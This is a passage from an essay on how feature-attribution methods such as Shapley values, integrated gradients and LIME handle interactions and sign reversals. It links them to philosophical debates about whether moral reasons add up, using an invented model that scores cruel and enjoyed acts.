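Keeling thinks that a defender of additivity can account for this case, because the real reason to panic is that the bomb will explode. A philosopher who is free to decide what counts as a reason can give that answer. But a model whose only inputs are the fates of the two villains must compute from them whether the bomb will explode, which requires an interaction between the inputs. All of these judgments are compatible with summing reasons, provided the weights may change from one situation to the next.

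### If the weights and the rule both vary

Dancy and other particularists reject both additive claims. Besides being holists about reasons, they hold that no finite formula, additive or otherwise, determines the verdict from the reasons. Berker argues that this leaves them without a coherent notion of a reason. They can't define a reason as something that would settle the matter if it were the only consideration, because it would then have to count the same way in every context.

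Particularists also cannot define a reason for an act as something whose removal would make the act less right. This definition is close to what an in-context effect measures, and Dancy rejects it with an example. It may be good to do something for a person partly because she is a friend, even though it would be better to do it for someone who is not a friend. Removing the friendship would then improve the act, although the friendship was a reason for it.

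The remaining possibility is that a reason for an act contributes to its being right. This makes sense if contributions sum, or if the rule cubes each weight before adding it, since the cube of a negative number is negative. But if the rule squares the weight, a reason against the act with a weight of −2 adds 4 to the case for it. If the rule multiplies two weights, whether one reason helps or hurts the case depends on the sign of the other's weight. Berker calls a rule "quasi-additive" if every reason for an act raises the total and every reason against it lowers the total. He doubts that particularists are entitled to assume that the true rule is quasi-additive when they also say that nobody could write it down.

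Lechler (2012), in *Do Particularists Have a Coherent Notion of a Reason for Action?*, replies that one can understand a reason's contribution in a particular case without knowing the rule for all cases. The full rule might be a patchwork that simply adds the weights in some contexts and, in others, doubles the weight of every reason against before adding. Both procedures respect valence, even if no finite statement specifies when to use each. Berker had warned that a patchwork can fail to respect valence. If the rule subtracts 500 whenever a certain reason has a weight of exactly 10, that reason really contributes −490. Lechler answers that this happens only with some combinations of procedures, and particularists need not have those in mind.

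Dancy makes the defence harder by saying that a second reason against an act can improve the case for it. Lechler explains how this could be true with a choice between two bars. Bar A has live music, but the musicians are bad. You then learn that they play folk, which you don't particularly like, but bad playing bothers you less in folk music, so you become less reluctant to go. In invented numbers, the bad playing might count −5 at first and −2 once you know the genre, while the folk music itself counts −1, so the total against going shrinks from −5 to −3.

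Lechler separates the direct contribution of the folk music, −1, from its indirect contribution, the +3 that comes from weakening another reason. The direct contribution has the right sign, and the direct contributions still add up to the total. This answers the charge of incoherence well, because it gives each reason a definite role in the case. But it relies on already knowing what the person likes and dislikes. Someone who saw only the totals, −5 before and −3 after, could just as well suppose that folk music was an attraction worth +2 and that the bad playing still counted −5.

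### Summation without atomism in attributions

Verdicts leave the same uncertainty about moral theories, since two theories can agree about which acts are permissible and disagree about why. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, call this the underdetermination of moral theory by deontic content. The invented model has the same property, since its scores fit formulas both with and without a reversal. Dietrich and List also show that any theory in a very large class can be represented by specifying which properties matter in a given context and how they matter. In these terms, borrowing a book no longer matters if the book was stolen. Enjoyment still matters when an act is cruel, so its reversal has to come from how enjoyment and cruelty matter together.

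A fixed linear model is additive in both senses, because it sums the features' contributions and gives each feature the same weight in every case. It can't reproduce the invented scores from enjoyment and cruelty, because the weight of enjoyment would have to be both +2 and −1. A local attribution is additive only in the sense that its numbers are summed, since the number it gives enjoyment may change from one act to the next. LIME is a partial exception because it uses the same weights for all the altered copies of a case, though it fits new weights for the next case. The objection that additive attribution presupposes atomism about reasons is therefore too general.

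Attributions with the same correct total can differ on whether a feature counts for or against an act. For the cruel act that the agent enjoys, the total of −7 can be split into −1 for enjoyment and −6 for cruelty, or into +2 for enjoyment and −9 for cruelty. Enjoyment counts against the act in the first attribution and for it in the second. Giving each feature its in-context effect would not solve this, because those effects, −1 for enjoyment and −9 for cruelty, sum to −10, which counts the interaction of −3 twice. Any method that has to arrive at −7 must divide that interaction between the two features, and the sign it gives to enjoyment can depend on how it does so.

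## How attribution methods divide an effect that depends on context

The Shapley value, integrated gradients and LIME each divide the invented model's interaction of −3 between enjoyment and cruelty by a fixed rule that does not depend on what the features mean.

### The Shapley value

With two features, the Shapley value averages each feature's effect over the two orders in which they can be added to the baseline, which here is an act with neither feature and a score of 0. Adding enjoyment first raises the score to +2, and adding cruelty then lowers it by 9 to −7. Adding cruelty first lowers the score to −6, and adding enjoyment then lowers it by 1 to −7. Enjoyment therefore gets (2 − 1)/2 = +0.5 and cruelty gets (−9 − 6)/2 = −7.5, which sum to −7, the score of the act with both features.

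For any number of features, the formula is

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

Here φ(i) is the Shapley value of feature i, n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of the other features, including the empty set. The term v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have their values from the case and the rest have their baseline values. The first bracket is the weight given to S, which is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S arrive before i. With two features, each set has a weight of 1/2. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2026) writes out the case of three features, where the weight is 1/3 if i arrives first or last and 1/6 for each of the two sets that contain one other feature. Every added feature doubles the number of sets. According to Sarpong and Commey, exact calculation is generally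 infeasible beyond about 20 features, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

A second formula gives the same numbers from main effects and interactions:

φ(i) = Σ m(T) / |T|.

This sum runs over every set T that contains i, and m(T) is a main effect if T has one member and an interaction if it has more. So each feature receives its whole main effect plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in. Enjoyment receives 2 − 3/2 = +0.5, and cruelty receives −6 − 3/2 = −7.5.

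The Shapley value divides an interaction equally among its features because the interaction enters the score only when the last of them is added, and in a random order each is equally likely to be last. According to *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023), it is the only attribution that divides interactions this way and satisfies linearity, meaning that the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of the attributions for each. If a model has no interactions, each feature's attribution depends on that feature alone.

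The term −3PC is symmetric, so cruelty and enjoyment each lower the other's effect by 3. Someone who accepts the table might still object to splitting the −3 equally, on the grounds that cruelty modifies enjoyment and not the other way round, but the four scores don't support any other division.

### When the sign disagrees with the in-context effect

Enjoyment has an in-context effect of −1 in the cruel act, but its Shapley value is +0.5, because that value is an average that gives half its weight to a comparison between two harmless acts.

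Suppose a feature has a positive main effect *a* and a single negative interaction *d* with another feature. Its in-context effect is *a* + *d*, and its Shapley value against the baseline with neither feature is *a* + *d*/2. The in-context effect is negative when the size of *d* is greater than *a*, but the Shapley value is negative only when the size of *d* is greater than 2*a*. When the size of *d* is between *a* and 2*a*, the two have opposite signs. For a main effect of +2, as for enjoyment, the possibilities are as follows.

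| Interaction | In-context effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| **−1** | +1 | +1.5 |
| **−2** | 0 | +1 |
| **−3** | −1 | +0.5 |
| **−4** | −2 | 0 |
| **−5** | −3 | −0.5 |

The Shapley value therefore becomes negative only when the reversal is strong. In the second row, cruelty disables enjoyment completely, but enjoyment still gets +1. In the fourth, enjoyment makes the cruel act worse by as much as it improves a harmless one. Its attribution is zero, the same as for a feature with no influence.

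Keeling's bomb, which explodes if exactly one of the two villains flips a switch, fits the fourth row. Let the model output 1 if the bomb explodes and 0 if it doesn't, and let the baseline be the case where neither villain flips a switch. Each flip then has a main effect of +1, and the interaction is −2. If both villains flip a switch, each flip gets an attribution of 0, even though removing just one of them would make the bomb explode.

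The in-context effect and the Shapley value can also have opposite signs over a range of contexts when features vary by degree. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) labels a feature "reversed" when its effect on its own and its effect in context have opposite signs. One of the paper's test functions is 2x₁ − 3x₁x₂, where x₁ has the same role as enjoyment in the invented model. Both features are uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, and the background is the whole population. If x₁ is 1, its in-context effect is negative whenever x₂ is above 2/3, but its Shapley value is negative only when x₂ is above 5/6. At x₂ = 0.8, the in-context effect is −0.2 and the Shapley value is +0.025.

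When an interaction involves more features, the Shapley value and the in-context effect have opposite signs over a wider range, because the Shapley value divides each interaction by the number of features in it while the in-context effect includes all of it. If the only interaction is among *k* features, the signs disagree when the size of *d* is between *a* and *k* times *a*. With a main effect of +2 and a five-way interaction, enjoyment could make an act worse by almost 8 and still have a positive Shapley value.

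A word's Shapley value still often has the same sign as its effect in the full sentence. In the film review that Fumagalli and colleagues studied, both were positive for "but". Its interactions with "bad" and with "enjoyable" were strong enough to outweigh its negative main effect, even after the Shapley value divided them among the words involved. A reader who saw only the Shapley value could have guessed correctly that "but" had a positive effect in the full sentence, though they could not have been sure.

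Interactions also affect the size of an attribution. *Shapley Sets* (Sivill and Flach, 2023) gives the function x₁ + 2x₂x₃, where every feature averages 0 and equals 1 in the case being explained. All three features get a Shapley value of 1, although setting x₂ or x₃ to 0 would change the output by 2 and setting x₁ to 0 would change it by 1. Oh looked for similar cases in models trained on real data, such as insurance costs and house prices. Among pairs of features with nearly the same Shapley value, Oh labeled between 45% and 57%, depending on the data set, as acting in different ways. In two predictions about wine quality, alcohol had Shapley values of 0.170 and 0.175, but it acted almost entirely on its own in the first, and other features amplified its effect in the second.

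### What the case is compared with

All the numbers for enjoyment so far come from comparing a cruel act that the agent enjoys with an act that has neither feature. Other baselines give different numbers and can change the sign. If the baseline is an equally cruel act that the agent doesn't enjoy, cruelty gets 0 because it is the same in both acts, and enjoyment gets the whole difference of −1.

Analysts often use many baselines, drawn from a background data set. Herren and colleagues show that the resulting Shapley values are the averages of the values calculated for each baseline separately. These averages are easy to calculate when each feature is independently present half the time, because the four kinds of act are then equally common.

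| Baseline | Enjoyment | Cruelty | Difference to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither feature** | +0.5 | −7.5 | −7 |
| **Enjoyed, not cruel** | 0 | −9 | −9 |
| **Cruel, not enjoyed** | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Both features** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average of the four** | −0.125 | −4.125 | −4.25 |

Enjoyment's attribution is now negative. In general, it is 0.5 times the share of background acts with neither feature, minus the share that are cruel but not enjoyed. It is positive if acts of the first kind are more than twice as common as acts of the second. A background of everyday behaviour would probably meet this condition easily, so enjoyment would count in favour of the cruel act. A background of cases that a court or a content moderator had to judge might not meet it, and enjoyment's attribution would then be negative for the same model's score of the same act.

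If the effect of more debt reversed depending on income, as Barocas and colleagues suggest it might, an applicant's debt could likewise get opposite signs under the two averages that US guidance lets lenders use as baselines.

The wording of a feature can also set the baseline without anyone noticing, because many programs use a row of zeros by default. In the invented model, that row represents a harmless act that the agent does not enjoy, and enjoyment gets +0.5. If the designer had recorded harmlessness instead of cruelty, the same row would represent a cruel act, and enjoyment would get −1. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point, and that the choice between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally change an attribution.

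The choice of baseline should depend on the question. Someone who asks why a model rated this act so far below ordinary harmless ones should use the baseline in the first row of the table. Someone who asks whether the agent's enjoyment lowered the rating should use an equally cruel act that he did not enjoy. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which covers models of physical systems such as heat flow, recommends always reporting the baseline with the attribution. That seems a minimum for moral judgments too, since a reader who doesn't know the baseline can't interpret even the attribution's sign.

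### Marginal and conditional backgrounds

Two common methods use a background data set to fill in the features that have not yet arrived. The marginal method takes their values from background cases chosen at random. The conditional method takes them only from background cases that share the features already present. The two methods agree when the features are independent, but they can differ sharply when features tend to occur together.

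Suppose that in the background data, people usually enjoy harmless acts and rarely enjoy cruel ones. Of every 100 acts, 40 are enjoyed and harmless, 40 are cruel and not enjoyed, 10 are both enjoyed and cruel, and 10 are neither. The marginal method gives enjoyment an attribution of 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.35.

The conditional method uses average scores. All acts average −2.3, while enjoyed acts average +0.2 because only one in five of them is cruel. Adding enjoyment first therefore raises the expected score by 2.5. Cruel acts average −6.2, so adding enjoyment second, after cruelty, lowers the score by 0.8 to −7. The average of the two changes is +0.85. Most of this credit has nothing to do with how the model treats enjoyment. It arises because enjoyment is a sign that an act is probably harmless, even though this act is known to be cruel.

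The conditional method can credit a feature that the model never uses. Sivill and Flach describe a model that adds x₁ and x₃, in data where x₂ always equals x₃. Because x₂ carries the same information as x₃, the conditional method gives them equal credit. Fumagalli and colleagues ran an experiment with four strongly correlated features, one of which had no influence on the true output. The conditional method gave all four equally large main effects.

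Critics of the marginal method object that it creates cases that cannot occur. For example, a model may have to score an act that kills someone and harms nobody, and its score would be a guess because its training included no such cases. Sarpong and Commey report that some researchers recommend the marginal method for almost every purpose, because the conditional method confuses association with causation, while others prefer the conditional method in risk management because it stays close to real data. Sarpong and Commey consider the marginal method the natural one for debugging. Checking whether a model counts enjoyment against a cruel act is a form of debugging, so an auditor should use the marginal method for it and check for impossible combinations.

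The choice of replacement method matters more for some datasets than for others. Oh ranked features by the size of their in-context effects, first using marginal replacement and then using replacement from similar cases. On a scale where 1 means identical order, agreement between the two rankings was about 0.8 for medical insurance costs but only 0.47 to 0.58 for California house prices, where features such as latitude and longitude are closely related.

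### Integrated gradients

For a case x and a baseline x′, integrated gradients gives feature i the attribution

IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

The derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes as feature i increases slightly. The integral averages this rate along the straight line from the baseline, where α is 0, to the case, where α is 1.

Applying this to the invented model requires letting the features take values between 0 and 1, so the score becomes f = 2p − 6c − 3pc. The derivative with respect to p is 2 − 3c. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), p and c both equal α, so this derivative averages 2 − 1.5 = +0.5. The derivative with respect to c is −6 − 3p, which averages −7.5. These equal the Shapley values because averaging along the line splits the contribution of any product of features equally among them.

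Increasing enjoyment raises the score up to α = 2/3 and lowers it beyond that point. The average derivative is positive because the first part of the line is twice as long as the second, and it covers acts that are less cruel than the one in question. At the end of the line, the derivative is 2 − 3 = −1, which is the in-context effect. The plain gradient, an older method that takes less computation, uses only this last value. It gives −1 for enjoyment and −9 for cruelty, so it recovers both in-context effects, but it is not additive.

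Another path between the same endpoints would divide the −7 differently. Adding all the enjoyment and then all the cruelty gives +2 and −9, while the opposite order gives −1 and −6. Sarpong and Commey explain that the endpoints fix the total but not how it is divided. The requirement to treat symmetric features alike, together with some related conditions, singles out the straight line, but they consider other paths defensible under other requirements.

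Yes/no features raise a further difficulty because nobody has defined what it means for an act to be 0.4 cruel, so the scores between the corners are arbitrary. Suppose the formula were f = 2p − 6c − 3p³c. The four acts in the table would keep their scores, because the cube of 1 is 1 and the cube of 0 is 0. But the derivative with respect to p would now be 2 − 9p²c, which averages 2 − 9/4 = −0.25 along the line. The attribution for enjoyment would therefore change sign, though the model would still judge every possible act the same way. The gradient at the case would go from −1 to −7 and no longer equal the in-context effect. The Shapley value would stay at +0.5 because it uses only the four real acts.

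A neural network may have had little training data near the points between a baseline and a case, and its gradients there can be erratic. *FRInGe* (2026) reviews ways of making integrated gradients depend less on a single arbitrary baseline. One is to average over baselines drawn from the data, which for the invented model and its four equally common acts gives −0.125 again. Another is to choose the baseline by the model's output, starting where the model is most uncertain. These proposals make the choice of baseline more principled, but the path still runs through cases other than the one in question.

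### LIME and its weights

The weighted sum that LIME fits to altered copies of the case is the function g that minimizes

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g), where g(z) = b₀ + b₁z₁ + … + bₙzₙ.

Each z is a row of ones and zeros that shows which features a copy keeps, and f(z) is the model's output for that copy. The weight π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original. The penalty Ω(g) is larger for explanations that use more features. The coefficients b₁ to bₙ are the attributions.

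The cruel act that the agent enjoys has four possible copies, counting the original. With equal weights and, for now, no penalty, the best fit has a constant of 0.75, a coefficient of +0.5 for enjoyment and one of −7.5 for cruelty. The coefficients match the Shapley values, but the fitted sum misses all four scores by 0.75. For the act itself, it gives −6.25 instead of −7. An analyst who checked the fit would see from these errors that the explanation was missing something.

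Equal weights are not what LIME is designed for, however, since its purpose is to describe the model near the case. Suppose that each removed feature multiplies a copy's weight by *w*, a number between 0 and 1. The original has weight 1, the two copies that lack one feature have weight *w*, and the copy that lacks both has weight *w*². Solving the least-squares problem gives enjoyment a coefficient of

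a + d/(1 + w) = 2 − 3/(1 + w).

The coefficient is +0.5 when *w* = 1, as before, 0 when *w* = 1/2, and about −0.73 when *w* = 1/10. As *w* approaches 0, it approaches the in-context effect of −1. So LIME gets the sign of the reversal right only if it is local enough. The user sets how quickly the weights fall, often by accepting a default, and this choice can determine whether enjoyment appears to count for or against the act.

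Locality makes the fit less accurate elsewhere. As *w* approaches 0, the coefficient for cruelty approaches −9 and the constant approaches +3. The fitted sum then matches the scores for the cruel act with and without enjoyment, but it gives an act with neither feature a score of +3 instead of 0. No weighted sum can match all four scores, so the weights only determine how the error is distributed among them.

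Lundberg and Lee showed that the Shapley value also solves a problem of this kind. *INSTASHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) gives the weights as proportional to 1 / [s(n − s)] divided by the number of sets of size s, where s is the number of features that a copy keeps. The weight is infinite when s is 0 or n, so the fit must be exact for the baseline and the full case. In the invented model, the main effects of +2 and −6 sum to −4, and the fit must lower them by a total of 3 to reach −7. Lowering each by 1.5 gives the smallest squared error. Unlike LIME's weights, which favour copies near the case, these weights are the same for copies near the baseline and copies near the case, so the Shapley value gives equal importance to the effect of enjoyment in a harmless act and its effect in a cruel one.

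If LIME's complexity penalty limits the explanation to one feature, LIME will list only cruelty, and an auditor will see no sign that enjoyment affected the score.

### Parity, where all of the effect is shared

In the invented model, enjoyment and cruelty have main effects as well as an interaction. At the other extreme, the parity function has no main effects. Its output is +1 if an even number of its *k* yes/no features are present and −1 if an odd number are. Keeling's bomb follows the same logic with two features.

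If each feature is independently present half the time in the background, the average output is 0, and it stays 0 until every feature is fixed. Parity is therefore a pure interaction among all *k* features. In every order of arrival, the first *k* − 1 features change nothing, and the last moves the expected output from 0 to +1 or −1. Each feature is last in 1/*k* of the orders, so each gets +1/*k* or −1/*k*, matching the output's sign. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) recalls that, against this background, any function of yes/no features is a weighted sum of such parities, each for a different set of features.

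Suppose the villain in London succeeds and the one in Chicago fails. The bomb explodes, the output is −1, and success in London and failure in Chicago each get −0.5. If the Chicago villain had also succeeded, both attributions would have been +0.5, even though nothing had changed in London. With 20 switches instead of two, flipping any one would still reverse the outcome, but each attribution would be only 0.05 in size. An auditor who ignored small attributions might discard every feature that the output depends on.

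*Explaining the data or explaining a model?* (2020) treats the case of two features as a success for the Shapley value, which divides the credit equally between two features that matter equally. A method that tests one feature at a time finds nothing, because the output is statistically independent of each feature alone, and the importance scores built into one popular type of tree model give all the credit to one feature. This is a fair defence of the Shapley value if the question is whether the model uses a feature. But the Shapley value doesn't show which way a feature counts, because anyone can calculate all *k* attributions from the output and the number of features alone.

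## What the sign of an attribution shows, in one case and on average

A positive attribution suggests that more of the feature would raise the output, a negative one that it would lower the output, and zero that the feature makes no difference. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) describes, for example, how Liu and colleagues used Shapley values to judge what would happen if cancer trials dropped some of their eligibility criteria. They took values near zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on survival.

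The cruel act in the invented model is a counterexample, since enjoyment has a Shapley value of +0.5 but removing it would raise the score. Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that, for a large class of methods and models, an attribution alone gives no guarantee about which way the output would move if the feature changed.

### Same attribution, opposite behaviour

The theorem covers methods that are complete (also called additive) and linear. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. This condition is weaker than the linearity that helps to single out the Shapley value, because it applies only to models without interactions. SHAP and integrated gradients are complete and linear.

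Bilodeau and colleagues also assume that the feature can vary continuously around its value in the case, and that the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood of interest. One training example outside it is enough. Finally, they assume that the model class contains models that behave in any chosen way near the case and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this condition.

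Suppose a user applies a rule to the attribution to decide whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases near the case. The rule has a lowest rate of correct answers among models whose output rises, and another among models whose output falls. According to the theorem, these two rates can't sum to more than 1, whatever the rule. A coin toss reaches that limit, with 0.5 for each, and so does always answering "rises", with 1 and 0.

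An example with one feature, x, illustrates the idea of the proof. Let x be 1 in the case and 0 at the baseline. One model outputs x. Another outputs 3x until x reaches 0.5, and 2 − x after that. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 in the case, so a complete method must give x an attribution of +1 in each. But a small increase in x beyond 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. The general proof keeps the model's behaviour near the case fixed and changes the model elsewhere to give the attribution any desired value.

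Any summary shorter than the model will be the same for some pairs of different models. The theorem is interesting because the two models can differ in exactly the behaviour the user wants to know about. But it is a worst-case result, so it does not imply that signs are wrong half the time in the models people actually train. How often they are wrong is an empirical question. The plain gradient avoids the problem for small enough changes because it measures the slope at the case itself and ignores the baseline.

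### Wrong signs without an interaction

Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate how often the sign is wrong in a family of simple models, axⁿ − x. The exponent n is fixed and at least 2, a is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the case is x = 1. They conclude that the sign of a complete and linear attribution differs from the sign of the slope with probability between 0.25 and 0.5, provided that xⁿ averages between 1/2 and 1 over the baseline.

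For example, let n = 2 and a = 1, so the model is x² − x, and let the baseline consist of −0.8 and 0.8 in equal shares. The model outputs 0 in the case, where x = 1, and 0.64 on average over the baseline, so x gets an attribution of −0.64. But the slope at x = 1 is +1, so increasing x slightly would raise the output. With this baseline, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs whenever a is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which covers about 31% of the models.

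The proposition states a condition only on the average of xⁿ, but the probability that the signs disagree also depends on the average of x. This probability falls in the stated range when x averages 0 over the baseline, as in centred data. A baseline fixed at 0.8 also meets the condition when n = 2, but the signs then disagree for only about 2% of the models, because the curve is nearly straight between 0.8 and 1. The probability therefore depends heavily on how far the baseline is from the case.

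The wrong signs in these models come from curvature, meaning that the effect of x depends on how much x there already is. For example, salt improves a soup up to a point and then spoils it, whatever else is in the pot. The reversal of enjoyment comes instead from an interaction, which these models can't have because they have only one input.

A model's output can't curve along a yes/no feature, because the feature has only two values. The theorem assumes continuous inputs, and Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to discrete inputs only if they have more than a few values. If a yes/no feature is present in the case, absent at the baseline and doesn't interact with other features, a complete and linear method gives its exact effect.

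An interaction between two yes/no features can have the same effect as the bending in the proof. We can compare the invented model with one that has no interaction, score = 0.5P − 7.5C, where P is enjoyment and C is cruelty.

| | Invented model | Model without interaction |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither feature** | 0 | 0 |
| **Enjoyed, not cruel** | +2 | +0.5 |
| **Cruel, not enjoyed** | −6 | −7.5 |
| **Both features** | −7 | −7 |
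| **Shapley value of enjoyment, both features present** | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| **Shapley value of cruelty, both features present** | −7.5 | −7.5 |
| **In-context effect of enjoyment, cruel act** | −1 | +0.5 |

Against the baseline with neither feature, the two models' attributions for the cruel, enjoyed act are identical. Enjoyment makes the act worse in one model and better in the other, and an auditor who saw only the attributions could not tell which model had produced them. One can build such a pair for any values of φ and e, because a main effect of 2φ − e and an interaction of 2(e − φ) give enjoyment a Shapley value of φ and an in-context effect of e. So the sign of the attribution is informative about the in-context effect only to someone who already knows something about the size of the interaction.

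### How the methods did on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, varying only the random seed. Five of the datasets were tables, on wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, the location of proteins in cells and the age of abalone. The other three were standard image datasets. For each dataset they drew 20 test cases and set two tasks. The recourse task, named after the problem of telling people how to get a better decision, was to determine whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output more. The spurious-feature task was to determine whether the output was unusually sensitive to a feature.

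They found the correct answers by brute force. For each case and feature, they made 20 copies of the case, varied the feature by up to 10% of its full range above and below its actual value, and recorded the outputs. They then tried to predict these answers from the attributions at 40 thresholds, using the signed value for recourse and the absolute value for spurious features.

SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the case) sometimes did much better. These three methods are local, which gave them an advantage because both tasks concern small changes to the case. LIME's copies also differed from the original only by small random noise, which brings its coefficients close to local effects. None of the three was reliable on every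 task, and on images every method was near chance.

The recourse results probably make SHAP and integrated gradients look worse than they are. The scoring treated a higher attribution as stronger evidence that raising the feature would help, but this rule fails even for a linear model. A feature with a weight of +2 and a value one unit below the baseline gets an attribution of −2, although raising it would increase the output. Many values are below the baseline when it is the average, but none are when it is each feature's minimum, which may partly explain why integrated gradients generally did better with the minimum baseline. Dividing each attribution by the feature's distance from the baseline would correct the linear case. The theorem is unaffected because it covers every rule a user could apply to the attribution.

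The experiments also excluded categorical features, so they don't measure how often signs go wrong for facts such as "it is cruel".

The closest later tests concern advice to people, and neither of the two below repeats the original experiment. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) examines SHAP and LIME as explanations for refused loan applicants, using three common types of model. It reports that both can highlight features that are uninformative or misleading for an applicant who wants a different decision. In *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*, Vo, Chau and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 people who could change one feature at a cost in order to lower their score. Those who followed LIME's linear approximation ended up worse off in 95% of cases.

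In such cases the sign may be right and the advice still bad. Vo and colleagues give the example of an insurance customer whose risk score is x², with x = 5. The tangent at this point slopes upward, which is correct, since lowering x lowers the score. But the saving it predicts for moving to x = 2 is 30 points, when the real saving is 21. If the burden of making the change is equivalent to 27 points, the change looks worthwhile but leaves the customer 6 points worse off.

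### Credit and advice

One can defend attributions by saying that the sign is correct and the reader has misused it. An example from Vo and colleagues supports this defense well, although they present it as a criticism of Shapley values. A model outputs x₁ − x₂², and a person has x₁ = 16 and x₂ = 4. If x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the background data, x₂² averages 13. This person's x₂² is 16, which lowers the output by 3 relative to that average, so x₂ gets −3. If x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 8, x₂² averages 28, and x₂ gets +12. The slope with respect to x₂ is −8 in both cases, so raising x₂ would lower the output whatever the background data.

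Both attributions correctly assign credit relative to a baseline. They show whether this person's x₂ led to a higher or lower output than other people's values would have. Reading them as advice about what to change is a mistake. Vo and colleagues similarly distinguish an explanation's epistemic role, helping people understand the model, from its strategic role, guiding them toward beneficial actions. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), which proves a different limit on rankings of correlated features, also accepts that SHAP computes each model's Shapley values correctly.

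This defence is convincing for models without interactions. The +12 reflects a definite comparison, since replacing this person's x₂ with other people's values would lower the output by 12 on average. The +0.5 for enjoyment is harder to defend this way because it averages the effects of enjoyment in a harmless act and a cruel one, and matches neither. Someone who asks whether enjoyment made this cruel act worse is asking about the act as it was, not for advice, and in the model, enjoyment did make it worse. A reader can therefore misread the sign either as a guide to what to change or as the difference the feature made in its actual context.

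A feature can get an attribution of zero and still affect a model's output. With an interaction of −4, for example, enjoyment gets zero in the cruel act although it affects the score of every act. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, distinguish features that never affect the output from those that have no effect near a particular case and those that have no effect only at a single point. They separate all three from features that are statistically or causally irrelevant.

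### When the sign can be trusted

If a feature pushes the output in the same direction in every context, every change that goes into its Shapley value has the same sign, and so does their average. The same holds for the slopes that integrated gradients averages. For numerical features, the attribution's sign also depends on whether the value is above or below the baseline. A designer can guarantee a constant direction by restricting the model in advance. But for yes/no features, a constant direction means that no reversal occurs, so the condition doesn't help an auditor who is trying to find out whether one does.

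A reference case that differs from the actual case in only one feature is more useful. *From Abstract to Actionable* (Xu, Chau and Burden, 2025) proposes calculating Shapley values against a single similar case, much as valuers price a home by comparing it with similar homes sold recently. If only one feature differs, it receives the whole difference in output, as enjoyment did when the baseline was an equally cruel act. Homes usually differ in several features, and the Shapley value then divides any interaction effects among those features, as before.

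Xu and colleagues also divide the difference between two homes' attributions by the difference in the feature, which gives, for example, a price per square foot. This corrects the sign when the feature's value is below the reference. But the result describes only the interval between the two homes. If the model is nonlinear, the next square foot could still have the opposite effect.

When none of these conditions holds, one can query the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues consider models with ten numerical features and an output that can't change faster than the inputs. They calculate that roughly 20,000 evaluations would be enough to guarantee detecting over 90% of the models in which a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. For a yes/no feature, one more run of the model is enough to find its in-context effect.

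### What an average hides

Auditors often want to know how a model treats a feature in general, which usually means averaging over many cases, but a feature that matters in every case can have an average effect of zero. If the four kinds of act in the invented model are equally common, enjoyment adds 2 to half of them and subtracts 1 from the other half, so its average effect is +0.5. If the interaction were −4, enjoyment would subtract 2 from the cruel acts, and the average would be zero.

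Like a Shapley value, the average depends on the mix of cases. If a share q of the acts are cruel, the average effect of enjoyment is 2 − 3q, which is negative when more than two thirds of the acts are cruel.

Partial dependence plots are a common way to show such averages. The analyst sets the feature to one value in every case, leaves the other features as they are, and averages the model's outputs. Repeating this for other values gives a curve. For the invented model, the average score is −3 without enjoyment and −2.5 with it, so the curve rises by 0.5.

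Individual conditional expectation curves (individual curves for short) draw one line for each case instead of averaging across cases. In the invented model, the lines for harmless acts rise and those for cruel acts fall, so the reversal is easy to see. This works very well with two features. With hundreds of cases and many features, the lines may show that a feature's effect varies, but they don't show what it varies with.

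### Splitting cases by context

*REPID* (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022) addresses this by sorting the individual curves into groups. The method first shifts each curve so that its mean is zero, which leaves only its shape. It then tries every split of the cases on every other feature and keeps the one that brings the curves closest to their group's average. It repeats this within each group until further splits bring too little improvement. This gives a partial dependence curve for each region, a group of cases that share certain feature values. For the invented model, one split on cruelty would recover both in-context effects of enjoyment exactly.

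Herbinger and colleagues tested the method on simulated data in which the slope of a feature x₂ depends on two others.

| Slope of x₂ | x₁ not above 0 | x₁ above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **x₃ = 1** | −8 | 0 |
| **x₃ = 0** | +8 | +16 |

In Dancy's terms, changing x₃ from 1 to 0 reverses x₂ when x₁ is 0 or less. Raising x₁ above 0 disables x₂ in the first row and intensifies it in the second. The four groups are about equally common, so the average slope is about +4, but no group has that slope. The method split first on x₃ and then on x₁, and the resulting regions accounted for 97.5% of the variation between the curves.

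On real data, the regions separate the effects less cleanly. Herbinger and colleagues trained a model to predict which passengers survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. On average, the predicted chance of survival fell with age until about 20 and then levelled off. For men in the middle and lower classes, it fell steeply from birth until 20 or 30. For women who were in the upper or middle class, or who had paid a high fare, it stayed high at every age and rose slightly until about 30. The regions accounted for 64% of the variation in the effect of age, so the curves still differed noticeably within them.

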